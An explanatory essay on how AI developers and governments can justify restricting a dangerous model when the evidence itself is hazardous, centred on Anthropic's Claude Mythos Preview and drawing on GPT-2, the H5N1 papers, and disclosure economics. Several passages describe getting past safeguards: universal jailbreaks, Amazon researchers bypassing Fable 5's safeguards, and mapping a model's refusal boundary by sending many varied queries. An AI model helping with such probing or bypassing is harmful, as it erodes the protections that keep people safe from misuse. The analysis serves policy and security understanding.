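# Restricting a dangerous AI capability without publishing the evidence: how the refusal can be justified

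## Refusing access when the reasons are dangerous to publish

AI developers, and sometimes governments, restrict access to a model or one of its capabilities because they judge open access too dangerous. A developer may withhold the model entirely, limit it to vetted users, block particular requests or recall a model already in use. People denied access usually want to know why, and in most disputes the party that imposed the restriction can answer by publishing its evidence. Sometimes it cannot, because the evidence would teach readers how to cause the harm. The usual term for this problem is an information hazard, which means a risk of harm from spreading true information.

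A recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the US company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it did not plan to make the model generally available and explained that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme also called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members of the programme may use the model only for defensive security work.

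The evidence for the decision was largely the software flaws. Anthropic reported thousands of serious ones that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Over 99% of them had not yet been patched, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the technical post by Anthropic's security researchers. A precise description of an unpatched flaw helps people attack machines that run the software. Anthropic was therefore asking outsiders to accept the decision while keeping most of the grounds for it secret.

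### Forms of restriction and who imposes them

Anthropic combined two forms of restriction on Mythos Preview by withholding it from the public and giving partners vetted access. Vetted access is becoming common. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre about an article in TIME, lists GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos as models whose developers restrict access over fears of misuse in biology or cybersecurity. Vetting has also become more elaborate. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

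A narrower restriction is to give users the model but have safeguards block certain tasks. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. This arrangement depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around them. A narrow jailbreak works on one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks and so gives its user something close to the unrestricted model.

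A recall takes away access that people already have and may have built their work around. The main example is the US government directive that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

A developer that declines to release a product is mostly exercising a business's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells and to whom. But a government that orders a model offline is using legal force, and people generally expect a public authority to give reasons that somebody can contest. In practice, private and government decisions can be hard to separate. In its April announcement, Anthropic said it was discussing the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview with US officials, but did not say what the officials advised.

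### Who is owed a reason

Different people need different amounts of explanation. A user whose request is blocked mainly needs to know whether the block was a mistake and where to contest it, which the developer can explain while revealing little or no secret evidence. An applicant the developer turns away needs to know the criterion and which part of it the application failed.

For rivals, the issue is fairness. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were launch partners in Glasswing. A competitor outside the programme could use neither the model nor the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic set aside for participants, and might reasonably ask whether security alone decided the list. Investors have a stake because a restriction changes what a developer can sell, and the claims behind it may affect software companies whose products contain the flaws.

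The public has the broadest stake in the decision but usually the least information about it. People depend on the vulnerable software, so they suffer if access is too loose, and they miss out on the model's benefits if access is too tight. The software's maintainers know more because they privately receive the technical details of flaws in their own software. But each maintainer sees only part of the evidence, which isn't enough to judge the whole decision.

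### Three ways to answer

A party that restricts access to a capability can give no reason for refusing, or only a general label such as "national security". This reveals very little to an attacker, but it also leaves everyone else unable to tell a sound refusal from a mistaken or self-serving one.

The other extreme is a full explanation, with evidence that any competent outsider can examine. This is possible when the danger has passed, as when everyone has patched a flaw, or when the model is dangerous but the reasons for withholding it are safe to publish.

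A middle option is a partial explanation backed by some check. The developer publishes its conclusion and whatever evidence is safe to release. For the rest, it might have an outside reviewer examine the evidence and vouch for it, or commit to publishing it by a certain date.

Computer security has long used this middle course. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer, allows time for a fix, and publishes the details only once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The deadline limits how long everyone else must take the researcher's word. Carlini and colleagues set theirs at 90 days plus a further 45 after the report to the affected party. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, leaves its timelines open-ended by default, which is easier on maintainers but gives outsiders no date for seeing the evidence.

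Withholding details of a software flaw is an imperfect analogy for withholding an AI model, because the details lose most of their danger once users have installed a patch. A model that can find flaws keeps that ability after maintainers have fixed the first few thousand, so the evidence may become safe to publish long before the model is safe to release.

### The GPT-2 precedent

Mythos Preview was not the first language model that a developer withheld on safety grounds. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the dataset, the training code or the full model's weights, the 1.5 billion numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run the model. It published a technical paper, samples of the model's writing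 and a much smaller version. It said it was worried that people would use the full model to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, such as misleading news articles, impersonations and phishing messages. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work.

The company then released larger versions in stages, with 345 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, while selected partners studied the full model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It published the full model in November 2019. One reason was a Cornell University survey in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so the last step seemed to add little risk. Another partner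 had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", adding that it could not be aware of every threat.

According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers at the time thought the episode was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. The absence of visible misuse afterwards did not settle the matter, because it would be expected whether the alarm had been false or the slow release had given people time to prepare.

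Later announcements of this kind tend to draw comparisons with GPT-2. Two days after the Mythos announcement, the personal blog kuber.studio published *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026), which opened with GPT-2. In both cases, a company described its own product as dangerously good, which is both a warning and an advertisement. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-signed the GPT-2 announcement, also later co-founded Anthropic.

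OpenAI could safely publish its reasons for withholding GPT-2 because the danger lay in the model's weights. Readers could look at the samples and the list of possible abuses and judge for themselves whether the forecast was plausible. Much of the evidence for restricting Mythos Preview, by contrast, was itself dangerous to publish.

### What Anthropic published in April 2026, and what it held back

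Along with the announcement, Anthropic issued a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. The *System Card* (2026) was the company's first for a model it was not making generally available.

System cards often report whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that the developer's safety policy sets in advance and that triggers extra safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Thresholds help justify a refusal because outsiders can compare the decision with a line the developer drew beforehand. They do not help much with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision to restrict access did not stem from the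 policy's requirements, and it concluded overall under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low. The refusal rested instead on the company's judgement of the model's cyber abilities, which the system card covers in a separate section.

The published results do show a large jump. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67. The gap was far wider in building exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a flaw. Using flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Carlini and colleagues reported 181 successes for Mythos Preview. However, the test environment lacked the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these were not attacks on Firefox as people use it. Anthropic also found,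 in a formal version of the test, that almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, although Mythos Preview still outperformed the older models after the testers removed those bugs.

Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits weighed heavily in the decision. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that Anthropic's researchers had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attack chains. Outside testers, whom the system card does not name, reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated ten hours or more. It failed in a simulation of an operational technology environment, which controls industrial equipment.

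Anthropic could publish nearly everything about flaws that maintainers had already patched. Carlini and colleagues explained, step by step, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let a remote attacker crash a machine. The developer Simon Willison checked this account on the day of the announcement. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the 25 March fix in OpenBSD's public records and saw that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. His search confirmed that the flaw was real and old, but could not establish that the model had found it without human help or that thousands more existed.

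When new flaws were too sensitive to describe, Carlini and colleagues sometimes showed how the model had turned older, publicly known flaws into working attacks instead. In one case, the model took less than a day to build an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, at a cost of under $2,000. These demonstrations are safer to publish, but they are weaker evidence. The researchers noted that in a few cases the model had referred to exploit walkthroughs that other people had already published.

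Anthropic withheld the technical details of the unpatched flaws and, in many cases, the names of the affected products. The withheld material included attacks on web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen, and a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. As evidence for the thousands of other findings, Anthropic offered a sample of 198 of the model's reports, which expert contractors had reviewed. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues inferred that, if the rate held, more than a thousand further critical flaws awaited disclosure. That inference is quite uncertain because Anthropic sent its most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not resemble the rest.

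The researchers conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the secret documents, and promised to release the documents once disclosure was complete. The deadline for releasing them is counted from the day Anthropic reports a flaw to its maintainer, so a flaw still waiting for human review has no publication date.

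The Glasswing partners could have offered a second opinion, but at first they had limited freedom to speak. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that Anthropic initially said it would share the partners' findings itself, then relaxed the arrangement a month later. According to Tech Brew, an Anthropic spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements.

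More evidence has since become public, though slowly. In a follow-up report, Anthropic said that reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 1,587 as valid. According to its public dashboard, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to open-source projects by 2 November, including some found by other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). To the company's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of these.

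## What an explanation gives away

Anthropic left the unpatched flaws out of the Mythos Preview announcement, but attackers could still learn from it that a language model can now find serious flaws in large numbers, and that browsers and operating systems are good places to look. Nearly every explanation for a restriction carries some risk of this kind, and the risk depends on which details the developer includes.

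The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), sorted the risks of sharing information partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint for a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a well-prepared team can work out. Showing that something is possible can also be enough to create a hazard. In Bostrom's example, once one country has built a nuclear bomb, others know that the effort can succeed.

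An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. People who want to cause harm have many methods to choose from, and anyone who points to a promising one shortens a long search. Bostrom noted that defenders can do this by accident. If they concentrate on the threat from viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. A developer who explains a refusal runs the same risk, because the explanation reveals which danger most worries some very well-informed people.

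Bostrom also described a signalling hazard, in which a statement or action reveals something about the person behind it. He catalogued ways information can do harm but did not try to measure how common or serious those harms are, so his typology helps a developer notice a risk but not decide whether to accept it.

### Six levels of detail

The table below shows six levels at which an explanation can stop, using the invented case of a model that can defeat a common type of electronic door lock. The levels are a rough working scheme, not an established standard.

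| Level | What the developer discloses | What an attacker gains | What an outsider can newly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A danger exists | The model is too dangerous to release | A reason to probe this model and similar ones | Only whether the developer's conduct fits the claim |
| Field | The danger concerns building security | A smaller area to search | Whether specialists in the field find the claim plausible |
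| Class of target | The model can defeat electronic door locks | A starting point, and a sign that the search will pay off | How many people use such locks and how bad a failure would be |
| Method | The weak step in the way the lock reads a card | Most of what a skilled attacker needs | Whether the attack makes sense, and whether specialists can reproduce it |
| Test results | Which versions of the attack worked, how often and at what cost | Knowledge of which versions to skip | Whether the evidence supports the size of the claim |
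| Working artefact | The program that opens the lock | An attack that needs little skill | Whether the program works |

An explanation can help attackers before it gives outsiders enough detail to check the claim. Naming the class of target may save a skilled attacker months of searching, but outsiders still can't confirm that the attack exists. They can test the central claim only if they have the method or the program, and publishing either would give a skilled attacker nearly everything they need.

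Attackers also differ in how much detail they need. A well-funded team may need only the idea, while someone with little skill gains almost nothing until a working program is available. A developer worried mainly about large numbers of unskilled attackers can therefore often publish quite a lot and withhold the program, but if the worry is a hostile state, even naming the class of target may reveal too much.

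Developers can disclose some levels of detail and withhold others. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's overall scores but withheld the methods behind its findings on unpatched vulnerabilities. A summary score confirms that a task is feasible but gives an attacker little practical help. Full test records are riskier because they include failed attempts, from which an attacker can learn what not to try.

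### How a refusal can leak

Saying nothing can also be risky. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. His example was *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Refusing to explain a restriction is most revealing when the developer usually explains them, because observers can reasonably guess that the reason is unusually sensitive. Similarly, if a company denies every false rumour about its models but answers one with "no comment", it has more or less confirmed that one. A list of vetted partners can also give information away. If nearly all of them make the same kind of product, the danger probably involves that kind of product.

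The pattern of blocked requests can reveal what a developer considers dangerous. An attacker can send a model hundreds of slightly different questions and record which ones the safeguards block. One block reveals little, but hundreds can show where the developer draws the line. A cluster of blocks on an otherwise ordinary subject shows the attacker where to look, and notices that give the exact reason for each block would speed up the search.

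A developer can make the boundary of a restriction harder to locate by blocking a wider area than it needs to, or by wording every refusal identically. Blocking a wider area denies legitimate users some harmless answers, and identical wording makes it harder for people to find out why the developer blocked them.

### A simple model of the cost

The cost of publishing dangerous details depends partly on how long they would otherwise have stayed secret and useful. A simple formula is:

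Cost of publishing = h × H × min(R, F)

Here h is how much publication raises the daily chance of an attack, and H is the harm the attack would do. R is the number of days until others rediscover the method, and F is the number of days until a fix is in place. The formula uses the shorter of R and F because publication stops adding risk once attackers would have had the method anyway or the method no longer works.

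Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.001, H is $1 billion, R is 60 days and F is 90 days. Each day of exposure then adds $1 million in expected harm, so 60 days add $60 million.

If the fix takes 70 days instead of 90, publishing still costs $60 million, because others would rediscover the method on day 60 anyway. The faster fix still prevents attacks by those rediscoverers, but the formula includes only the harm that publication adds. If the fix takes 30 days, the cost falls to $30 million. If no fix is possible, the cost depends entirely on R, which is hard for a developer to estimate because it concerns other people's secret work. Rediscovery is a real possibility, as the case of the quantum attack circuits that Google withheld in March 2026 showed.

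Treating R and F as known dates can also mislead. Suppose instead that rediscovery and the fix each have a constant daily chance of happening, independently of each other, and still take 60 and 90 days on average. The earlier of the two then happens after 36 days on average, so the expected cost is $36 million.

The model leaves out the benefits of publishing, such as letting outsiders check the decision and helping defenders protect themselves. It also treats R and F as constant, although publication may speed up the fix and a partial hint may speed up rediscovery. A single value of h doesn't capture the differences between attackers. After one skilled team rediscovers a method, publishing it still adds risk because less skilled people still lack it.

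Adding up daily chances works only over short periods. Over 60 days the formula gives a 6% chance of attack, close to the exact 5.8%, but over 1,000 days it gives 100% when the true figure is 63%. The formula also treats a 6% chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $60 million, which most people would not accept for an irreversible catastrophe.

### Who is slowed by withholding

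The crudest part of the model is its single date for rediscovery, because withholding slows some people much more than others. Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (July 2026, since revised) models those differences. It is about releasing AI models, not explanations, but in both cases the value of secrecy depends on who could get the same thing another way.

Commey divides the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and scattered defenders. When a developer withholds a model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, might steal it, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign release. Defenders with few resources often don't have these options. Opportunistic adversaries mostly act only when access is cheap and easy.

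In Commey's model, the time each group needs to find an adequate substitute is random, with a constant chance of success at every moment. For the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. The model gives earlier access more weight, and its first result is that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

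A second result is that the faster a group finds substitutes, the less release adds to its capability. If a group finds substitutes at rate λ per year and the model is worth q to it, immediate release adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to its capability at time t, where e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have no substitute. With the baseline rates and the same q for every group, release adds about 0.39q to sophisticated adversaries after one year and 0.50q to defenders. Opportunistic adversaries, who have almost no substitutes, gain nearly the full q.

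Release is therefore not the right choice just because defenders are slower than adversaries to find substitutes. The misuse it enables among opportunistic attackers may outweigh the help to defenders, and nobody can recall published weights. Commey also gives an example in which adversaries find substitutes faster, but release still helps them more than it helps defenders because the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence.

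The paper compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, public release with safeguards, and public release with minimal restrictions. Early access resembles Project Glasswing, except that Anthropic has not promised to release Mythos Preview's weights. Early access gives defenders a head start only if they deploy their protection before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, a one-year window succeeds only about 11% of the time, and even an endless one would barely improve those odds. At the baseline speeds, the same formula gives a one-year window about a 70% chance of success.

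Commey then ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Public release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and they depend heavily on the input ranges he chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

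The evidence on these quantities is thin. Commey cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That suggests substitutes become available quickly, although people still have to turn a capable model into a working attack or a deployed defence. In the same month Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to investigate a break-in using commercial models. Safeguards stopped those models from processing the attack records, so the company finished the investigation with an open-weight model on its own machines. This was a clear case of a restriction slowing a defender, but one incident can't show how often that happens.

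Commey asks decision-makers to record the evidence needed to test a claimed delay. A release memorandum should name the time horizon and the groups affected, estimate each group's chance of access with and without release, and give evidence for how each group would turn access into harm or protection. It should also state what would reopen the decision, such as a new foreign model, a sharp fall in running costs or a failure to deliver promised patches. Commey warns that restriction can protect a developer's revenue whether or not it improves security. A record of whom the restriction delays would help outsiders judge whether it does improve security.

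### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

Biologists had already tested whether a partial explanation could work. In 2011 two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, separately made H5N1 bird flu capable of spreading through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 did not pass easily between humans, but it was often fatal to those it infected. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012) reports 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012.

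The central idea was public before anyone proposed withholding the details. Fouchier made his announcement at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, an account of the controversy. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" and that the press seized on the story. In Bostrom's terms, the idea and attention hazards had already occurred, so withholding the details could protect only the data.

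Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both. Couriers began delivering the manuscripts to eight members on 12 October, with instructions to destroy them afterwards, and the wider board then deliberated for five and a half weeks, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes.

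On 20 December the government announced the board's advice that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements, including an article in which board members called the advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The board had agreed unanimously that the possible harm from full publication exceeded the benefits. It could not enforce its advice, which the government passed to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation.

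The plan also required a way to give the missing details to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government said it was working on one, and the journals made their cooperation depend on it. In Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, a researcher named Steinbruner said that he and his colleagues had identified this need about five years earlier and told the board, to no effect. Paul Keim, who chaired the board, said that distributing sensitive information was "not our job".

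In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full papers and the versions with details removed under tight security. Some observed that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing, because the experiments used familiar techniques. The group also saw no practical way to share the details confidentially with recipients around the world. It concluded that partial publication was not viable for these papers, given the urgent public health need for the results. Keim told CIDRAP News (2012) that he was disappointed.

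The American effort to build a sharing system was failing too. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, said the government had initially led members to believe that selective sharing would be possible. By late March it was telling them about legal and security obstacles, including export control laws, the radio station WUTC (2012) reported.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the changes they described did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought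 the results could improve surveillance, and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu.

The six dissenters read the same Fouchier manuscript and reached the opposite conclusion. They considered the manuscript "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that health agencies could use the findings soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a dangerous strain in time. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive research selectively.

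It is hard to say how much of the reversal came from new evidence and how much from the failure of the sharing plan. Fouchier's and Kawaoka's revisions did change the evidence before the board. One author had clarified, for example, that ferrets did not die when they caught the modified virus through the air. Kawaoka believed that the board now better understood the public health value, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. But board member Ken Berns said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work", because no good international channel existed and no agency would take it on. The board had also relied on unpublished disease data and a classified briefing, so outsiders could not fully check the decision to publish either.

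The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April. Dutch export controls were still blocking one manuscript earlier that month, the radio station WRVO (2012) reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. The journals never carried out the plan to publish conclusions without methods.

Removing the methods might have delayed people without the relevant skills, but experts could probably have worked them out once they knew the result. Public health workers would have lost details they wanted, because nobody had set up a way to send them. A developer that withholds technical evidence needs to check whether an expert could reconstruct it from what is published. It also needs a working way to get the evidence to legitimate users before it removes anything.

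The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (November 2012) lists four attributes of H5N1 research that might justify restricting its communication: the research creates a risk of substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and misuse would take little extra information or rare skill. These correspond roughly to H, h and F in the cost model, but the list omits R, the time until others would find the result themselves. The board acknowledged that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments", and it left the design of a controlled-access system to further discussion among governments, publishers, scientists and the public.

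## How outsiders judge a refusal they cannot check

The members of the bird flu board disagreed, but they had all read the manuscripts. Most people affected by a restriction on an AI model have seen none of the evidence and must judge mostly from the restriction itself. The restriction is some evidence that the model is dangerous, because developers presumably restrict dangerous models more often than harmless ones. That evidence is weaker if developers often restrict models for other reasons.

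### What a bare refusal is worth as evidence

Suppose a developer announces a new model, refuses to release it and gives no reason. The model may be dangerous. It may also be too expensive to run for millions of users yet, or the developer may want the attention that a forbidden product gets. An observer should weigh these explanations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

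Suppose that before the announcement, an observer puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%. They expect developers to restrict 90% of dangerous models and, because of cost or publicity, 30% of harmless ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and developers would restrict 18 of those along with 24 of the 80 harmless ones. Since 18 of the 42 restricted models would be dangerous, the observer should now put the chance of danger at about 43%.

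The refusal more than doubles the observer's estimate, but the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. The size of the change depends on the ratio between the two chances of restriction, here 90 to 30. The table keeps the 20% starting point and varies what else the observer knows.

| What the observer knows | Chance of restriction if dangerous | Chance of restriction if harmless | Chance of danger after the refusal |
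|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the developer refused | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| The developer is short of computing capacity | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The refusal will cost the developer a lot of revenue | 90% | 5% | 82% |
| The developer restricts nearly every new model at first | 90% | 90% | 20% |

A refusal is more convincing when it hurts the developer, since a developer with a harmless model would have little reason to accept the loss. Observers can't learn whether a model is dangerous from a refusal that the developer would have made anyway.

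Observers who start with different opinions will still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, even if they all reason correctly. With the same 90 and 30, someone who first put the chance of danger at 5% should raise it to about 14%, and someone who started at 50% should raise it to 75%.

Statements from other organizations may add less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a partner company says it also considers the model dangerous. If it reached that view from its own tests, and its statement carries the same three-to-one weight, the observer's probability rises from 43% to 69%. If the partner is repeating what the developer told it, the probability should stay at 43%.

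### When silence should count as bad news

In this calculation the observer treats the developer's silence as neutral, but economists have argued for a harsher reading. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it at no cost, and who may keep quiet but can't lie. Both economists concluded that buyers should take silence as a sign of the worst quality.

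Suppose three developers have each restricted a model. An outsider who saw the evidence would put the chance that the restriction was justified at 90% for the first developer, 60% for the second and 20% for the third. If all three keep quiet, the outsider can't tell them apart and gives each the average, about 57%. The 90% developer would do better by publishing, so it publishes. The average for the other two then drops to 40%, so the 60% developer has a reason to publish too. That leaves only the weakest case, and an outsider who follows this reasoning will assign 20% to any developer that stays silent.

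This result needs publication to be free. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that even a fixed cost of publishing changes the outcome. In a simple version, the strength of the developers' evidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing costs c on the same scale. Developers below some threshold t stay silent, so outsiders credit silence with the average of that group, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gains equally from publishing and from silence:

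t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If c is 0.1, the fifth with the weakest evidence stay silent, and outsiders should still think poorly of them. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, so outsiders can't infer anything from silence about the strength of the evidence.

What a developer loses by publishing hazardous evidence isn't fixed either. The most convincing details are usually the most dangerous, so the developers with the strongest cases may lose the most by publishing. Suppose the 90% developer would lose the equivalent of 75 points and the others nothing. Publishing would leave it with 15, which is worse than the 20 it would get if everyone took it for the weakest, so it keeps quiet. The 60% developer still publishes. The outsider now knows that a silent developer has either the best case or the worst, and can only assign the average of 55%.

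That is bad for honest developers and convenient for dishonest ones, who can say that their evidence is too dangerous to show. But observers still have good reason to be suspicious when a party leaves out facts that would help no attacker. A developer can usually say who assessed the evidence, how much computing capacity a general release would need and who profits from the restriction. A government can name the law it relied on and the agency that did the assessment.

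People don't always assume that silence hides bad news. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the disclosure game in a laboratory and found that the players receiving information were not suspicious enough of silence (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). Players with poor results could therefore benefit from saying nothing, even though disclosure was free.

### The dispute over the Mythos claims

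When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it supported its refusal with some evidence. It published scores, details of patched flaws and cryptographic hashes of secret documents, but critics focused on the parts they couldn't check.

One complaint was that the claim of "thousands" of serious flaws rested on a review of only 198 reports. The critics were right that in April the figure was Anthropic's own projection from a sample that wasn't random. Anthropic's later review gave the figure more support, because reviewers confirmed as real about nine in ten of the findings they assessed. But a real flaw may be less severe than the model rated it, and Anthropic still chose and reported the sample.

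Another explanation, a commercial one, was that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to sell the model widely and cited safety because it sounded better than admitting a shortage. Capacity does seem to have mattered for later models of the same class. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when Claude Fable 5 went back on sale in July, Anthropic let subscribers on most paid plans use at most half their weekly limit on it for the first week, then charged for it separately.

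The way Anthropic sold that model also suggests that cost isn't the whole explanation. Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so they should cost about the same to run. A shortage of computing power would explain rationing both, but not offering one to everyone and the other only to a few partners. However, this evidence is from June, and Anthropic may have had less capacity in April.

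The most technical objection was that weaker models could find the same flaws. Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for software security, argued this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026). He gave small, cheap models the sections of code that contained flaws Anthropic had showcased, and reported that they recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. But Fort had already picked out the relevant code, and recognising a bad function in a short section of code is a different task from finding it in a whole operating system. The objection also leaves out building working attacks, which had worried Anthropic's researchers most.

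Supporters had reasons that didn't depend on Anthropic's word. Simon Willison, who thought the restriction sounded necessary, pointed to maintainers of major open-source projects. They were already seeing AI-generated bug reports change from mostly worthless to mostly real. Their experience was with other models, but it made the claimed abilities more plausible.

Outsiders can also treat the conduct of better-informed parties as evidence. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that after the announcement, foreign governments and companies pressed for access so that they could secure their own software, and US officials approved a list of 111 organisations to receive it. The US Treasury took charge of the administration's response because it feared attacks on the financial system. Some of these organisations had access to the model or to Anthropic's staff, so their alarm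 is stronger evidence than a newspaper's. It would be stronger still if each had reached its view independently, but many were probably reacting to the same announcement.

The later evidence makes it hard to argue that the danger was invented. It does not show whether computing capacity also influenced the timing, which Anthropic could have disclosed without helping an attacker.

### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

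When a company restricts its own product, outsiders may suspect that the reason was cost or publicity rather than danger. Those explanations don't fit a government that orders another company's product off the market. When the US Commerce Department did this to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, the alternative explanations were that officials had misread the technical evidence, were pursuing a political quarrel, or had another security concern they preferred not to name. Some reporting soon supported each of these.

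Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that officials had not objected. Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic.

Herrera and Nolan drew on more than half a dozen people involved for their account of what happened next. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials while speaking to them about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he called Bessent the same day. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy stressed that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading developers' models,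 including those of Anthropic's rivals.

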